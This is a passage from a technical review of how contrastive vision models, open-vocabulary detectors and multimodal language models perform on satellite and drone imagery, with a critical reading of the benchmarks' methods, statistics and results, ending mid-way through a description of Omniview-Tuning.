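Newer contrastive models do somewhat better. *Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 12 collections. With the single prompt "a satellite image of a {class}", OpenAI's ViT-L/14 averaged 64.1%, MetaCLIP 67.8% and SigLIP 2 69.8%. SigLIP 2 was within 1.5 points of the best model retrained on aerial images.

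MetaCLIP led OpenAI's CLIP by 20.6 points on the rendered objects of ImageNet-V+, but by only 3.7 points on the satellite collections. Better web data seems to have helped the newer model much more with odd views of everyday objects than with land seen from space. The tests differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a gain on one kind of unusual view may not carry over to another.

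### Finding objects and naming them

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five open-vocabulary detectors on LAE-80C without tuning them on aerial images. LAE-80C combines parts of four older collections and has 3,592 images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories.

Precision P is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall R is the share of the labelled objects that it finds. F1 combines them:

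$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best detector, OWLv2, drew 21,408 correct boxes and 47,058 wrong ones, and missed 65,150 objects. This means 31.3% of its boxes were correct (precision) and it found 24.7% of the objects (recall). Its F1, which is low whenever precision or recall is low, was 27.6%.

Tsourveloudis also ran one of the detectors, Grounding DINO, in three modes to see how much the list of names mattered. In the global mode, it received all 80 names for every image. In the oracle mode, it received only the names of the categories present in the image, 3.2 on average. In the single-category mode, it received those same names in separate runs, one name per run. The last two modes are diagnostic, since a real user doesn't know in advance what an image contains.

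| Detector and mode | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| LLMDet | 44.1 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Grounding DINO, single-category | 60.4 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Grounding DINO, oracle | 69.7 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| YOLOE | 36.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| YOLO-World | 42.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Grounding DINO, global | 11.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

F1 was about fifteen times as high in the single-category mode as in the global mode. Tsourveloudis concludes that the main bottleneck is confusion between category names, rather than failure to see the objects. Some of the categories are easy to confuse. "Vehicle" appears alongside "small car", "passenger car" and "pickup truck", and a "working chimney" differs from an "unworking chimney" only in whether smoke is coming out.

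The counts don't support this conclusion well, though. The ratio is large mainly because Grounding DINO found very few objects when it had all 80 names. It found 218 that way and 3,409 when it had the right names one at a time, so it still missed 96% of the objects. With only one name at a time, no other name competes for a box, so confusion between names can hardly explain the remaining misses.

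A list of 80 names seems to hurt a detector when the names overlap or when the detector already matches images to names poorly. Length alone is not the problem, because Grounding DINO does well on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs that also has 80 categories.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to the other four detectors. Tsourveloudis compared the modes only on Grounding DINO and doesn't state which mode the others ran in. If the detectors ran in different modes, the table ranks them on different tasks.

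Some of the missing 96% comes from how the test filtered boxes. The program first discarded every box with a confidence below 0.35, so a later cut-off of 0.1, which Tsourveloudis chose to keep recall high, could not bring those boxes back. The high precision and very low recall are consistent with a cut-off that is too strict for unfamiliar images. Varying the cut-off would show how many objects the detector had located with low confidence.

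Another filter removes duplicates by deleting the less confident of two boxes when they have the same category and overlap by more than 10%. This can delete correct boxes in crowded scenes. Suppose cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide are parked side by side, with their centres 2.5 m apart, in a row at 45° to the edges of the image. The upright box around each car is about 4.5 m square, and neighbouring boxes overlap by 22%. The filter would delete every second box, so even a perfect detector could find only half the cars.

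The rule for counting a box as correct is unusual too. The usual measure of overlap is called intersection over union (IoU). Tsourveloudis used intersection over area (IoA), which measures how much of the true box G the predicted box P covers, and required at least 70%:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|},\qquad \mathrm{IoA}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|}$$

If the predicted box is the right size but slightly out of place, an IoA of 70% corresponds to an IoU of about 54%, so the rule is about as strict as the usual 50% threshold. It is more lenient with boxes that are too large, because IoA doesn't penalise the extra area. In one example, Grounding DINO drew a single box around two neighbouring basketball courts. That box covers 100% of each court, but its IoU with either is at most about 50%. The rule therefore can't be the reason for the low recall.

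Tsourveloudis attributes the remaining failures to training on ground-level images, where detectors learn features such as a car's wheels, which are invisible from directly above. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The paper describes the training images as "exclusively" ground-level in one place and "primarily" ground-level in another, without evidence for either. "Exclusively" is doubtful because OWLv2 learned from WebLI, which has 10 billion image-text pairs from the web. If satellite images made up 0.03% of WebLI, as in the rough estimate for LAION-2B, it would contain about 3 million of them.

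The other doubtful premise is that all the test images were taken with the camera pointing straight down. The paper also describes the collection as varied in camera angle, with images from low-flying drones as well as satellites.

Scores also differed widely within the benchmark. LLMDet's F1 reached 53% on DIOR, whose images usually show a moderate number of clearly visible objects. The detectors' cumulative scores then fell sharply when the test reached images from FAIR1M, which has many more objects per image and 37 categories that include closely related types of ships and vehicles. Both collections show the ground from above, so most of the drop must come from crowding, object size or the categories.

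### What changes besides the angle

A comparison between ImageNet and EuroSAT, or between COCO and LAE-80C, changes at least five other things along with the camera's angle.

Scale is one difficulty, because it varies far more in satellite and aerial images than in everyday photographs. In the collections that Roberts and colleagues gathered, the ground covered by one pixel ranges from 6 centimetres to 1 kilometre across.

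Objects also appear at more varied angles in aerial images. A car lying diagonally in the image fills only about 41% of the upright box a detector draws around it, and the rest is mostly asphalt.

Some collections also use false colour, in which near-infrared light appears as red, red as green and green as blue. Healthy plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light, so forests look red. Roberts and colleagues added "false-colour" to their prompts for two such collections, but CLIP scored only 28% on the one with four categories and 43% on the one with two, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some models that were weaker overall scored higher. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have adapted more closely to natural images. Uneven category sizes could also explain this, because a weak model can score well by always favouring the most common category.

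Aerial images often lack the surroundings that help people judge what they are looking at. A street photograph usually shows an object with the sky, the ground and things of known size. Satellite datasets consist of tiles, which may cover a single patch of grass or an entire region. A SAT-4 tile is 28 metres across, while a tile in a collection of smoke images is 256 kilometres across, and nothing in the image indicates its scale to the model. Large tiles may also contain several kinds of land use but have only one correct label.

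The category names come from specialists, and some are copied from computer files. In *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski (2025) rewrote "bareland" as "bare land" and "AnnualCrop" as "annual crop land" before giving them to CLIP. Even in plain English, a name like "permanent crop land" rarely appears in photo captions.

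To find out how much each factor matters, researchers need comparisons that change one factor at a time. The next table lists some.

| Factor | Comparison that changes little else | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | The same vehicle, at the same size in pixels, from shallow and steep angles | The matched drone photographs in RSLiveBench-UAV make this possible |
| Size in pixels | The same photograph, whole and in full-size tiles | Gains of about 20 points on remote-sensing questions for two current models |
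| Orientation | The same nadir image, turned by different angles | Tests on flat characters, where similarity fell after about 30° |
| Colour | The same scene in natural and false colour | Low scores in *SATIN*, but on different scenes |
| List of names | The same images with different candidate names | Grounding DINO's recall rose from 0.3% to 3.9% |

The wording of the prompt is the easiest factor to vary on its own, because the images and the image encoder can stay the same. Changing the wording is also the remedy that takes the least effort.

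### Better prompts for overhead images

Tsourveloudis put "Aerial view of" before each category name given to the detector Grounding DINO. Precision rose from 60.4% to 92.6%, but recall fell from 3.9% to 2.3%, which lowered F1 from 7.4% to 4.5%.

With the phrase, the detector found 2,014 objects instead of 3,409 (41% fewer) and made 160 false detections instead of 2,233 (93% fewer). The phrase may have helped the detector tell correct boxes from false ones, or it may only have lowered all its confidence scores, so that fewer boxes passed the fixed cut-off. One could test this by raising the cut-off for the plain prompt until it also found 2,014 objects, then counting its false detections. If there were about 160, the phrase would have done no more than a stricter cut-off could. The phrase could be useful to someone who wants few false alarms, but it doesn't help to find more objects.

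When Tsourveloudis listed synonyms such as "aircraft" and "plane" beside each category name, F1 fell from 5.9% to 5.0%. Some synonyms are broader than the original category. For example, "boat" led the detector to mark small pleasure craft, while the benchmark's ship categories are mostly commercial vessels.

Prompt wording helps more with naming whole scenes, though not by much. Baltzi and colleagues compared the single prompt "a satellite image of a {class}" with an average over several similar templates, such as "an overhead image of a {class}", and with descriptions written by language models. For the descriptions, they gave GPT-5 information about an image collection and asked it to write questions suited to it. Smaller open models answered the questions for each category, and CLIP's text encoder turned each answer into a vector. The average of these vectors represented the category.

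They also tried centring, which leaves the prompts unchanged and subtracts the collection's average image vector from each image's vector. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the 12 collections. Llama 3.1 wrote the descriptions.

| Model | One template | One template, centred | Several templates | Descriptions | Descriptions, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 64.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 68.5 |
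| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 71.3 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 71.2 |

Without centring, the richer descriptions did worse than a single short template for all three models. Baltzi and colleagues think the descriptions add details that do not help separate the categories. Using several templates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP by 2.3 points but lowered SigLIP 2's by 1.5 points, so prompt advice for one model may not suit another.

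Centring helped every model in the table, and the reason is easy to see from the arithmetic. Let x be an image's vector, t_c the vector for category c, scaled to length 1, and μ the average image vector. Then

$$\cos(x-\mu,\,t_c)=\frac{x\cdot t_c-\mu\cdot t_c}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every category, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. The term μ·t_c is the average similarity between category c and all the images in the collection. Centring therefore ranks categories by how much better each one matches this image than it matches the collection on average.

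Suppose, with invented numbers, that "farmland" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the images in a collection, because most overhead images look a little like fields, and "airport" has an average of 0.20. An image of an airport has similarities of 0.26 to "farmland" and 0.25 to "airport", so the model chooses "farmland". Centring subtracts the averages, which leaves 0.01 for "farmland" and 0.05 for "airport", and the model chooses correctly.

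Part of the error on satellite images is therefore a constant bias towards certain names, which a user can remove without labelled images or retraining. The user needs a collection of images to average, and the categories in it should be fairly balanced. In a survey where nine out of ten images show farmland, centring would lower the score of the correct name.

For MetaCLIP, centring with one template worked about as well as centring with descriptions (71.2% against 71.3%). The best combination raised SigLIP 2 only 1.4 points above its score with one plain template. Newer models therefore seem to have little left to gain from better prompts, whether written by hand or by machine.

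Learned prompts raise accuracy much more, but they need labelled images. Dimitrovski and colleagues tested CoOp on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. CoOp replaces the opening words of the prompt with four vectors and trains them on a few labelled images from each category. The image and text encoders stay frozen. With 16 labelled images per category, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 82.6% on EuroSAT and from 61% to 85% on average over nine collections.

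CoOp leaves the image vectors unchanged, so this gain of 24 points comes entirely from moving the category vectors. The gain is consistent with OpenAI's early comparison, in which the encoder's output separated satellite scenes far better than the category names did. It doesn't prove that the names were unfamiliar, because if the encoder places all overhead images in an unexpected region, moving the category vectors towards that region will also raise accuracy. The learned vectors don't correspond to any words, so no user could type an equivalent prompt.

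Another method, MaPLe, adds learned vectors to the image encoder as well as the text encoder. With the same 16 images per category, it reached 92.8% accuracy on EuroSAT, 10 points more than CoOp, but its average over the nine collections was only about 3 points higher. On most collections, the vectors added to the text encoder accounted for most of the accuracy these methods gained.

Even with the best learned prompts, models consistently confused dense, medium and sparse residential areas with one another, railways with railway stations, rivers with lakes, and crops with pasture. A different camera angle would not resolve some of these errors, because the people who labelled the images decided where medium housing ends and dense housing begins.

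## Question-answering models on drone and top-down images

Multimodal language models answer open-ended questions, whereas contrastive models pick a name from a list. Researchers can therefore also ask the language models how many cars a drone photograph shows, which way a truck points or how high the drone was flying. The best current models can usually find the same car in two drone photographs, but they do poorly at recognising its make. Scores fall as the drone climbs and as its camera tilts down, though the published averages don't separate the two effects.

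### Answers that survive rotation

*TDBench*, which Hou and colleagues also used for their cropping and altitude experiments, has 2,000 main questions, 200 for each of ten abilities. Most of the pictures come from public drone collections, but those for the counting questions come from a driving simulator, because it gives the exact number of objects. Hou and colleagues gave the models every picture at 512×512 pixels and did not tell them that the view was from above.

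A photograph taken straight down has no natural top, so in one benchmark the model answers each question four times, with the picture turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and words such as "top-left" changed to match. A question counts as correct only if the model gets it right all four times.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best of the 16 models and answered 75.5% of the questions correctly when it saw each picture once. It was right at all four rotations 57.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 32% (0.755⁴ ≈ 0.32) expected if its answers at the four rotations were independent.

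The 32% figure is calculated as if all questions were equally hard, but Gemini scored 94.5% on one ability and 47% on another. Repeating the calculation for each ability and averaging the results gives 40%, which is still far below 57.3%. So if Gemini gets a question wrong at one rotation, it is likely to get it wrong at the others too, probably because the object or the question is hard whichever way the picture is turned.

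Gemini scored 75.5% on one pass but 57.3% when it had to answer correctly at every rotation, so about a quarter of its correct answers failed at some rotation. Some of those were probably lucky guesses. If Gemini knew 67% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options, it would get about 75.5% right on one pass and about 67% right on all four passes. Guessing would then explain about 8 of the 18 lost points, and sensitivity to rotation the other 10. But some questions have only two or three options, and if all had two, guessing could explain the whole drop.

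The table gives scores in per cent for three of the models. Only the first column comes from a single pass.

| Ability | Gemini 1.5 Pro, one pass | Gemini 1.5 Pro, all four | GPT-4o, all four | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the whole scene | 94.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| Saying whether an object is present | 89.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 43.0 |
| Placing an object in a 3×3 grid | 88.5 | 71.5 | 43.5 | 71.0 |
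| Recognising an attribute, such as colour | 88.0 | 74.0 | 61.0 | 70.5 |
| Relating the positions of objects | 82.5 | 62.0 | 41.5 | 58.0 |
| Rejecting things not in the picture | 73.0 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 76.0 |
| Comparing attributes of objects | 71.0 | 56.5 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Marking an object with a box | 69.0 | 36.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Counting | 52.5 | 28.5 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Spotting changes between two pictures | 47.0 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 17.0 |

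Models named whole scenes well at every rotation, much as contrastive models do with satellite scenes. Counting was poor even on one pass.

Some of the low scores probably come from a flaw in the test. In *TDBench*, Qwen2.5-VL 7B marked only 13% of objects correctly on a single pass, although Hou and colleagues required only that the centre of its box fall inside the true box. In *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, the same model correctly marked 69% of described objects in other drone photographs under a stricter rule. The most likely explanation is that *TDBench* misread the model's coordinates.

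The rotation rule also can't catch a model that always gives the same answer. The smallest model in the test, a version of LLaVA with half a billion parameters, scored highest at comparing attributes, with 67.5% on one pass and 66.0% over four. Hou and colleagues call this exceptional, but a model that ignored the picture and always chose the more common answer would produce the same pattern.

These models, from 2023 to early 2025, are now old. *TDBench* has no matching ground-level questions about the same objects, so its scores can't show how much viewpoint affects performance. The absolute scores also mean little because Hou and colleagues removed questions that all of their trial models answered correctly. They assumed, without measuring it, that people would score close to 100%.

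### Current models on new photographs

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *RSLiveBench-UAV*, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026. They flew the drones themselves, so the models are unlikely to have seen the photographs in training. They plan to replace one of four scenes each month and keep the answers secret for at least four months. For the first results, they tested 30 models on 35,491 question records, nearly all about vehicles, from ten scenes.

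GPT-6 Astra scored 59.9 out of 100 overall. ACE-Brain-0.6-9B scored 43.3, the highest of the "embodied" models, which are trained to guide robots. GeoChat, an older model specialised in remote sensing, scored 8.3. The next table shows some of the 17 tasks behind these totals.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | ACE-Brain-0.6-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | GeoChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle's length and width | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 1.1 |
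| Finding the same vehicle in a second photograph | 96.8 | 76.2 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| The direction a vehicle points | 77.4 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| The camera's height and pitch | 66.7 | 18.3 | 28.5 | 17.7 |
| Counting vehicles | 57.2 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 25.4 |
| The drone's direction as seen from a vehicle | 53.3 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| Make and model, from all photographs of the vehicle | 26.3 | 2.3 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
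| Make and model, from one photograph | 14.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 1.9 |

Zhou and colleagues calculate the overall score by giving partial credit for near misses, averaging the tasks within each of four groups, and then counting each group equally, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. Some tasks hardly depend on the picture. For example, a model can guess 4.7 m from the usual length of cars and earn full marks for a car that is 4.5 m long, because the guess is within 5%. Other tasks are nearly impossible, such as naming the hour of the day, on which Astra scored 10.0.

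Results on which way a vehicle is pointing are more informative. A random guess would score about 6, and 27 of the 30 models scored below 15. The other three were GPT-5.6 Luna at 33.7, Astra at 77.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.1. So until recently, models did little better than chance at telling which way a car faced in a drone photograph, and the strongest ones now usually get it right. *RSLiveBench-UAV* does not indicate what changed.

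Astra's lead is partly due to its size. Most of the other models tested have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and none are from Google or Anthropic.

Zhou and colleagues take GeoChat's result as a sign that training on overhead images doesn't ensure good performance on such tasks. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it. GeoChat combines a CLIP encoder with Vicuna 1.5, a language model from 2023, so GeoChat's age could explain much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues also gave zero to any answer in the wrong format. Another remote-sensing model, GeoLLaVA-8K, scored 0.1 overall and zero on most tasks, which looks more like a formatting failure than an inability to recognise vehicles. Strict formats can lower general models' scores too. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 0.5 on vehicle length and width, against 96.7 for the 9-billion version, probably because it did not answer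 in millimetres as required.

Scores carry over to new places better when a test covers more scenes. Zhou and colleagues found that the pattern of scores from one scene had an average correlation of 0.74 with the pattern from another, compared with 0.92 between groups of four scenes. A drone test from one car park could therefore be misleading about what each model does well.

### Thinking longer

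Zhou and colleagues ran Astra at its lowest reasoning effort. They then tried five effort settings on one task, using a small subset of the questions, and the score rose from 57.2 at the lowest setting to 77.2 at the highest. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest added only 1.1 points.

That gain was on a single task, in which the model estimates the drone's azimuth and elevation as seen from a vehicle. A person might do this in steps, by finding the car's front, judging how much of its side is visible, and turning both into angles. It makes sense that more reasoning helps here, but the result doesn't show whether it would help a model recognise an unfamiliar roof.

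An earlier experiment suggests that step-by-step reasoning can also lower scores. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MM-UAVBENCH*, tested two small models on drone images with and without such reasoning. Reasoning raised their average scores by 2.6 and 5.6 points, with clear gains in counting and in judging which way a vehicle was turning. But one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, lost about 14.5 points on questions about what particular objects had done or would do. Dai and colleagues suspect that when a model misjudges or misplaces the object at the start, the extra steps add further errors.

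### How scores change with height and pitch

To see how the camera's position affects scores, Zhou and colleagues sorted their photographs into three bands of height (up to 40 m, 40 to 80 m, and 80 to 120 m) and four of pitch (about 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°). They then averaged the scores on eight of the tasks in each band for 12 representative models.

All 12 models scored lower with the camera pointing straight down (90°) than at a 30° pitch, and ten scored lower in the highest band of camera heights than in the lowest. Astra, the strongest model in the test, lost 11.8 points across the pitch range and 15.8 points across the height range.

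Zhou and colleagues averaged over all pitches for the height result and over all heights for the pitch result, so these averages do not separate the effects of height and pitch. They give no table that crosses the two, though one could be made from their data. If the drone took more of its steep photographs from high up, some of the loss at 90° is due to height. But at a fixed height, the shallow views are taken from farther away, so the loss at 90° may understate the effect of the angle.

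The eight tasks also test more than recognition, including naming the weather, estimating the camera's latitude and longitude, and guessing the hour. A photograph taken at a pitch of 30° usually shows the fronts of buildings and things in the distance, while one taken from straight above shows roofs and tarmac. A person would lose the same clues, so part of the decline comes from the picture containing less useful information.

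Some of the bands also have few questions. In the highest one, only nine questions ask for the nearest or farthest vehicle, and they make up an eighth of the average. One more mistake on these questions lowers a model's average by about 1.4 points, so Astra's 15.8-point loss could change noticeably with a few more questions.

Recognising a vehicle's make and model is the task closest to naming an object from an unusual angle, and the vision-language models did worst on it. They received a crop of a single vehicle. A correct make with the wrong model earned half marks, so Astra's score of 26.3 could mean, for example, the right make for 40% of vehicles and the full name for 12%. The scoring accepted no alternative names for a make, which probably lowered scores somewhat. The photographs may also not show what identifies a car, since badges, grilles and lights are on the front and back, and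 a view from directly overhead hides most of them. Without human scores on the same crops, it is hard to tell how many of these errors a careful person would avoid.

Zhou and colleagues had each model name a vehicle separately in crops from several photographs of it, then took the most common answer. This added 12.3 points for Astra and 6.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models therefore recognised some vehicles from most positions and missed them from a few, as one would expect if certain views were the problem. A drone that circles a car could use the same method without a better model.

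### The same events from the air and the ground

Dai and colleagues tested models on 5,702 multiple-choice questions about real drone images and videos. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 55.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.6%. People scored 80.4% on a tenth of the questions. One task asks what a person or vehicle will do next, such as how a car will travel at a junction. Some of its questions come with pictures of the same event from both a drone and the ground, unlike those in the tests described so far.

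The ten models tested averaged 54.4% accuracy with the drone's view, 55.3% with the ground view and 51.9% with both. The air and ground scores differ by about one point, but judging by the percentages there were only 34 questions. Each question is therefore worth about 3 points, and the test could easily miss a real gap of several points. Individual models' scores can vary widely between views. GPT-4o scored 44.1% from the air and 61.8% from the ground, a difference of six questions. The task also suits a drone, since a view from above shows the layout of a junction better than a view from the pavement. It tests whether models can predict movement, so a model could name every vehicle correctly and still fail.

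Dai and colleagues concluded instead that models can't combine two views, since most did worse with both than with the better of the two alone. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the better of two noisy scores is high partly by luck. Compared with the average of the single-view scores, using both views lowered the score by 3 points, or one question. On a larger set of questions with two drone views of an event, the second view raised the average score from about 46% to 48%. It is reasonable to conclude that a second view gave these models little benefit.

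The counting scores in this test need careful reading because people did poorly too. They chose the right number only 42% of the time for objects of a given category and 29% for objects that matched a description, where guessing would score 20%. The wrong options could be within 15% of the true count, and few people can tell 40 sheep from 46 at a glance. Several models did better than people on these questions. People were right 82% of the time about how a vehicle or person was turning, compared with 52% for the best model. Some models favoured one answer, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B hardly ever chose "left" or "right".

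### Relating two views

Matching a drone picture with a street picture is harder than understanding either one. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AeroGround* with 2,250 questions about simulated towns, factories, forests and deserts. Most questions include at least one picture from a drone and one from the ground. The best of 16 models, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-2.0-pro, scored 54.4%. People scored 93.3%, and random guessing would score 24.6%.

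Doubao and people both scored 83.3% at ordering objects by their distance from another object, which a model can often do from one picture. Doubao scored 50.0% at finding the object in one view that matched a marked object in the other, while people scored 100%. On matching several objects at once, it scored 30.6% and people scored 93.3%. The human scores on all 11 tasks are multiples of one thirtieth, so they may be based on about 30 questions per task, although Yi and colleagues write that four people answered the full set. The differences in matching are too large for a small sample to matter much.

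Different kinds of question offer different chances of a lucky guess, so Yi and colleagues also adjusted for chance:

$$\mathrm{CAA}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-R}{1-R}$$

The adjusted score corrects accuracy for random guessing, so a model that guesses gets 0% and a perfect one gets 100%. Doubao's accuracy on single matches was 50.0%, but random guessing gives 23.6%, so its adjusted score is about 35%. Averaged over the models, the adjusted score was 24.7% on questions that did not require carrying information from one view to the other, and 9.2% on those that did. The latter score was similar in both directions, at 9.6% from air to ground and 8.8% from ground to air.

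On average, the models scored about the same with top-down drone pictures (35.3%) as with pictures from the drone's forward-facing camera (35.8%). Doubao did better with top-down pictures, 55.6% against 49.9%. The angle could still matter, because most models were only about 11 points above guessing in either case, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. The questions also test alignment between two views. A top-down picture helps with this because it works like a map, which may offset the difficulty of its unfamiliar look.

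The relative direction of the two cameras mattered more. The average was 36.7% when the drone's forward camera and the ground camera pointed in roughly the same direction, and 33.1% when their directions differed by 45° or more. Doubao fell from 52.4% to 42.4%. When the cameras are on opposite sides of a car, one picture shows its front and the other its back, and left and right are swapped. A model could correctly name the car in each picture without recognizing that it is the same one.

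By comparison, Astra scored 96.8 at finding the same vehicle in two drone photographs. Yi and colleagues did not test Astra, so part of the difference may come from the model. But two drone photographs usually both show the car's roof, its parking bay and the neighbouring cars, while a drone photograph and a pedestrian's photograph may show none of the same surfaces of the car.

Because the pictures are simulated, Yi and colleagues tested nine models on 300 questions about real road junctions, filmed from drones and from the ground. On the same types of task, a model's simulated and real scores differed by 2.6 points on average, with a correlation of 0.92. The simulation therefore seems to rank models about as real pictures would, at least in traffic scenes.

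### Naming, finding and estimating height

*UAVBench and UAVIT-1M*, the largest of the drone tests, combines 21 existing collections into about 966,000 test samples and tests naming an object separately from finding it. In one task, the researchers gave each model the coordinates of a box and asked what was inside. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 87% to 95% of the time on six of the task's nine collections, where the categories are broad and the scoring is lenient ("vehicle" counts as correct for a car or a bus). Its accuracy fell to 27.5% on a collection with 223 kinds of object.

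The models did much worse at finding objects. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did best among the open models on most collections when asked to draw boxes around every object of a category. Its average precision, which combines how many objects it finds and how many of its boxes are correct, was 15% on the easiest collection and under 2% on VisDrone. When given the box, it named the contents correctly 50% to 70% of the time on most collections. A model of this kind will therefore often identify a marked object correctly but mostly fail when asked to mark all the cars.

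The researchers also asked the models how high the drone was flying. Gemini chose the right broad band of altitude 56.5% of the time, gave the right whole number of metres 9.6% of the time, and was right to a decimal place 1.1% of the time. Open models almost never got an exact height. This is unsurprising, because one photograph usually doesn't contain enough information to work out the height. Cars can appear the same size from a low drone with a wide lens and a high drone with a narrow one.

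### What tuning on drone images changed

The same researchers built UAVIT-1M, a set of about 1.24 million questions and answers on 789,000 drone images, and tuned three older open models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and GeoChat) on it. Scores rose on most tasks. The tuned models gave the exact height in metres 37% to 52% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% before tuning, and did better than Gemini.

The training and test images come from the same collections, with the same cameras and usual flying heights, so the models may have learned a link between object size and height that holds only for those cameras. A model that has learned one drone's field of view can work out its height from the size of a car in the image, but would be wrong for a drone with another lens. The test doesn't include unfamiliar cameras for this question, so the gain may not carry over to them.

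The clearest check is to compare two collections of drone video, only one of which is represented in UAVIT-1M. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, at naming what is happening in the picture.

| Model | Familiar collection, before | After | Unfamiliar collection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 60.3 | 93.1 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
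| GeoChat | 64.1 | 88.5 | 83.7 | 93.5 |

The models had less room to improve on the unfamiliar collection, but that can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 gained almost nothing there when it was still wrong on 17% of the images. Much of the gain on the familiar collection probably came from learning its labels. Some of the largest gains also came from learning the format. Before tuning, MiniGPT-v2 scored almost zero at naming the object in a box, and afterwards it scored 84% to 93% on all nine collections. It could name what was happening in 60% of drone pictures, so it could recognize cars, and tuning must have taught it mainly how to read the coordinates and phrase the answer.

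The researchers attribute the poor results before tuning to training on internet images, which differ from drone images in camera angle and in the size of objects, some only 10 pixels across. Their tuning hints that at least part of the problem lies after the image encoder. They froze the encoders, all from the CLIP family, and trained only the connector and the language model. Any improvement therefore came from better use of information that the encoder already supplied, as with the classifiers trained on CLIP's output that do so well on satellite scenes.

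Tuning barely helped with drawing boxes, and LLaVA-1.5 and GeoChat still had an average precision below 2% on all eight collections. LLaVA-1.5 had learned to name objects in a given box with more than 90% accuracy on most collections, but its input images were 336 pixels wide, and a distant car may cover less than one patch at that size. Tuning the language model can't restore an object's position if the encoder's output no longer contains it. Yi and colleagues also froze the encoder when they tuned two Qwen3-VL models on 9,475 questions about paired drone and ground views, and accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.2 points.

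## Training on many views of the same object, or re-rendering the input view

When a camera can't move to a better position, researchers can train the image encoder to give an object nearly the same vector from every side, or they can leave the model unchanged and redraw each unusual picture from a familiar angle. Training has improved results on rendered objects but somewhat weakened other abilities, and redrawing has worked for robot arms at a table. There may be no published test of either method on drone or satellite photographs.

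### Captions for 4.6 million views

Omniview-Tuning (Ruan et al., 2024) is the main example of the training approach for contrastive models. The method needed captioned pictures of the same object from many sides, and existing multi-view collections had no captions, so Ruan and colleagues built a dataset called MVCap. They made it from about 21,000 virtual objects in Objaverse (a public library of 3D models), the 1,000 rendered objects of IM3D, and about 78,000 real objects filmed for the video collection MVImgNet. They rendered each virtual object from 100 random directions and took roughly 30 frames of each real object from the videos. MVCap contains 4.6 million image-text pairs, a little over half of which show real objects.

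The program drew the virtual objects only from the upper hemisphere, which is the useful half for views from above. If the directions were spread evenly over the hemisphere, the share at an elevation of e or more would be 1 − sin e. About 13 of the 100 views would then be at 60° or steeper, but only one or two would be within 10° of straight down.

InstructBLIP, a multimodal language model, wrote the captions. When simply asked for a description, it made the same mistakes that the data was meant to correct. For example, in captions for eight views of the same couch, it called the object a couch three times, a bed three times and a chair twice. Ruan and colleagues therefore included the known category in the request, and InstructBLIP then called the object a couch in all eight captions.

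This only works if someone already knows what the object is. Even a view in which nobody could recognise the couch gets a caption that names it, which may teach the model to guess. The example captions mention pillows, leather and frames but not the camera angle, so they probably do little to teach the model what "from above" looks like.

### Drawing the odd views towards the centre

The ordinary contrastive loss brings two views of a couch together only indirectly, through captions whose wording varies. Ruan and colleagues added a term that compares the pictures themselves. The simplest version would reduce the distance between every two views of an object, but 100 views make 4,950 pairs. Their version compares only a few views with a central vector:

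$$\min\;\Big[L+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in O_i}\max\big(d(z_{ij},c_i)+m,\;0\big)\Big]$$

L is the contrastive loss from the first section, z_ij is the vector for view j of object i, and c_i is the object's centre. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. O_i is the set of the K = 5 views farthest from the centre, and λ = 1 is the weight on the new term. The margin m shifts the point at which a view stops adding to the loss. Since d is never negative, the cut-off at zero only matters if m is negative, and the term then ignores views that are already close enough to the centre.

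The centre is a weighted average of all the object's views:

$$c_i=\sum_j\frac{\omega_{ij}}{\sum_h\omega_{ih}}\,z_{ij},\qquad \omega_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sum_{h\in Q_{ij}}d(z_{ij},z_{ih})}$$

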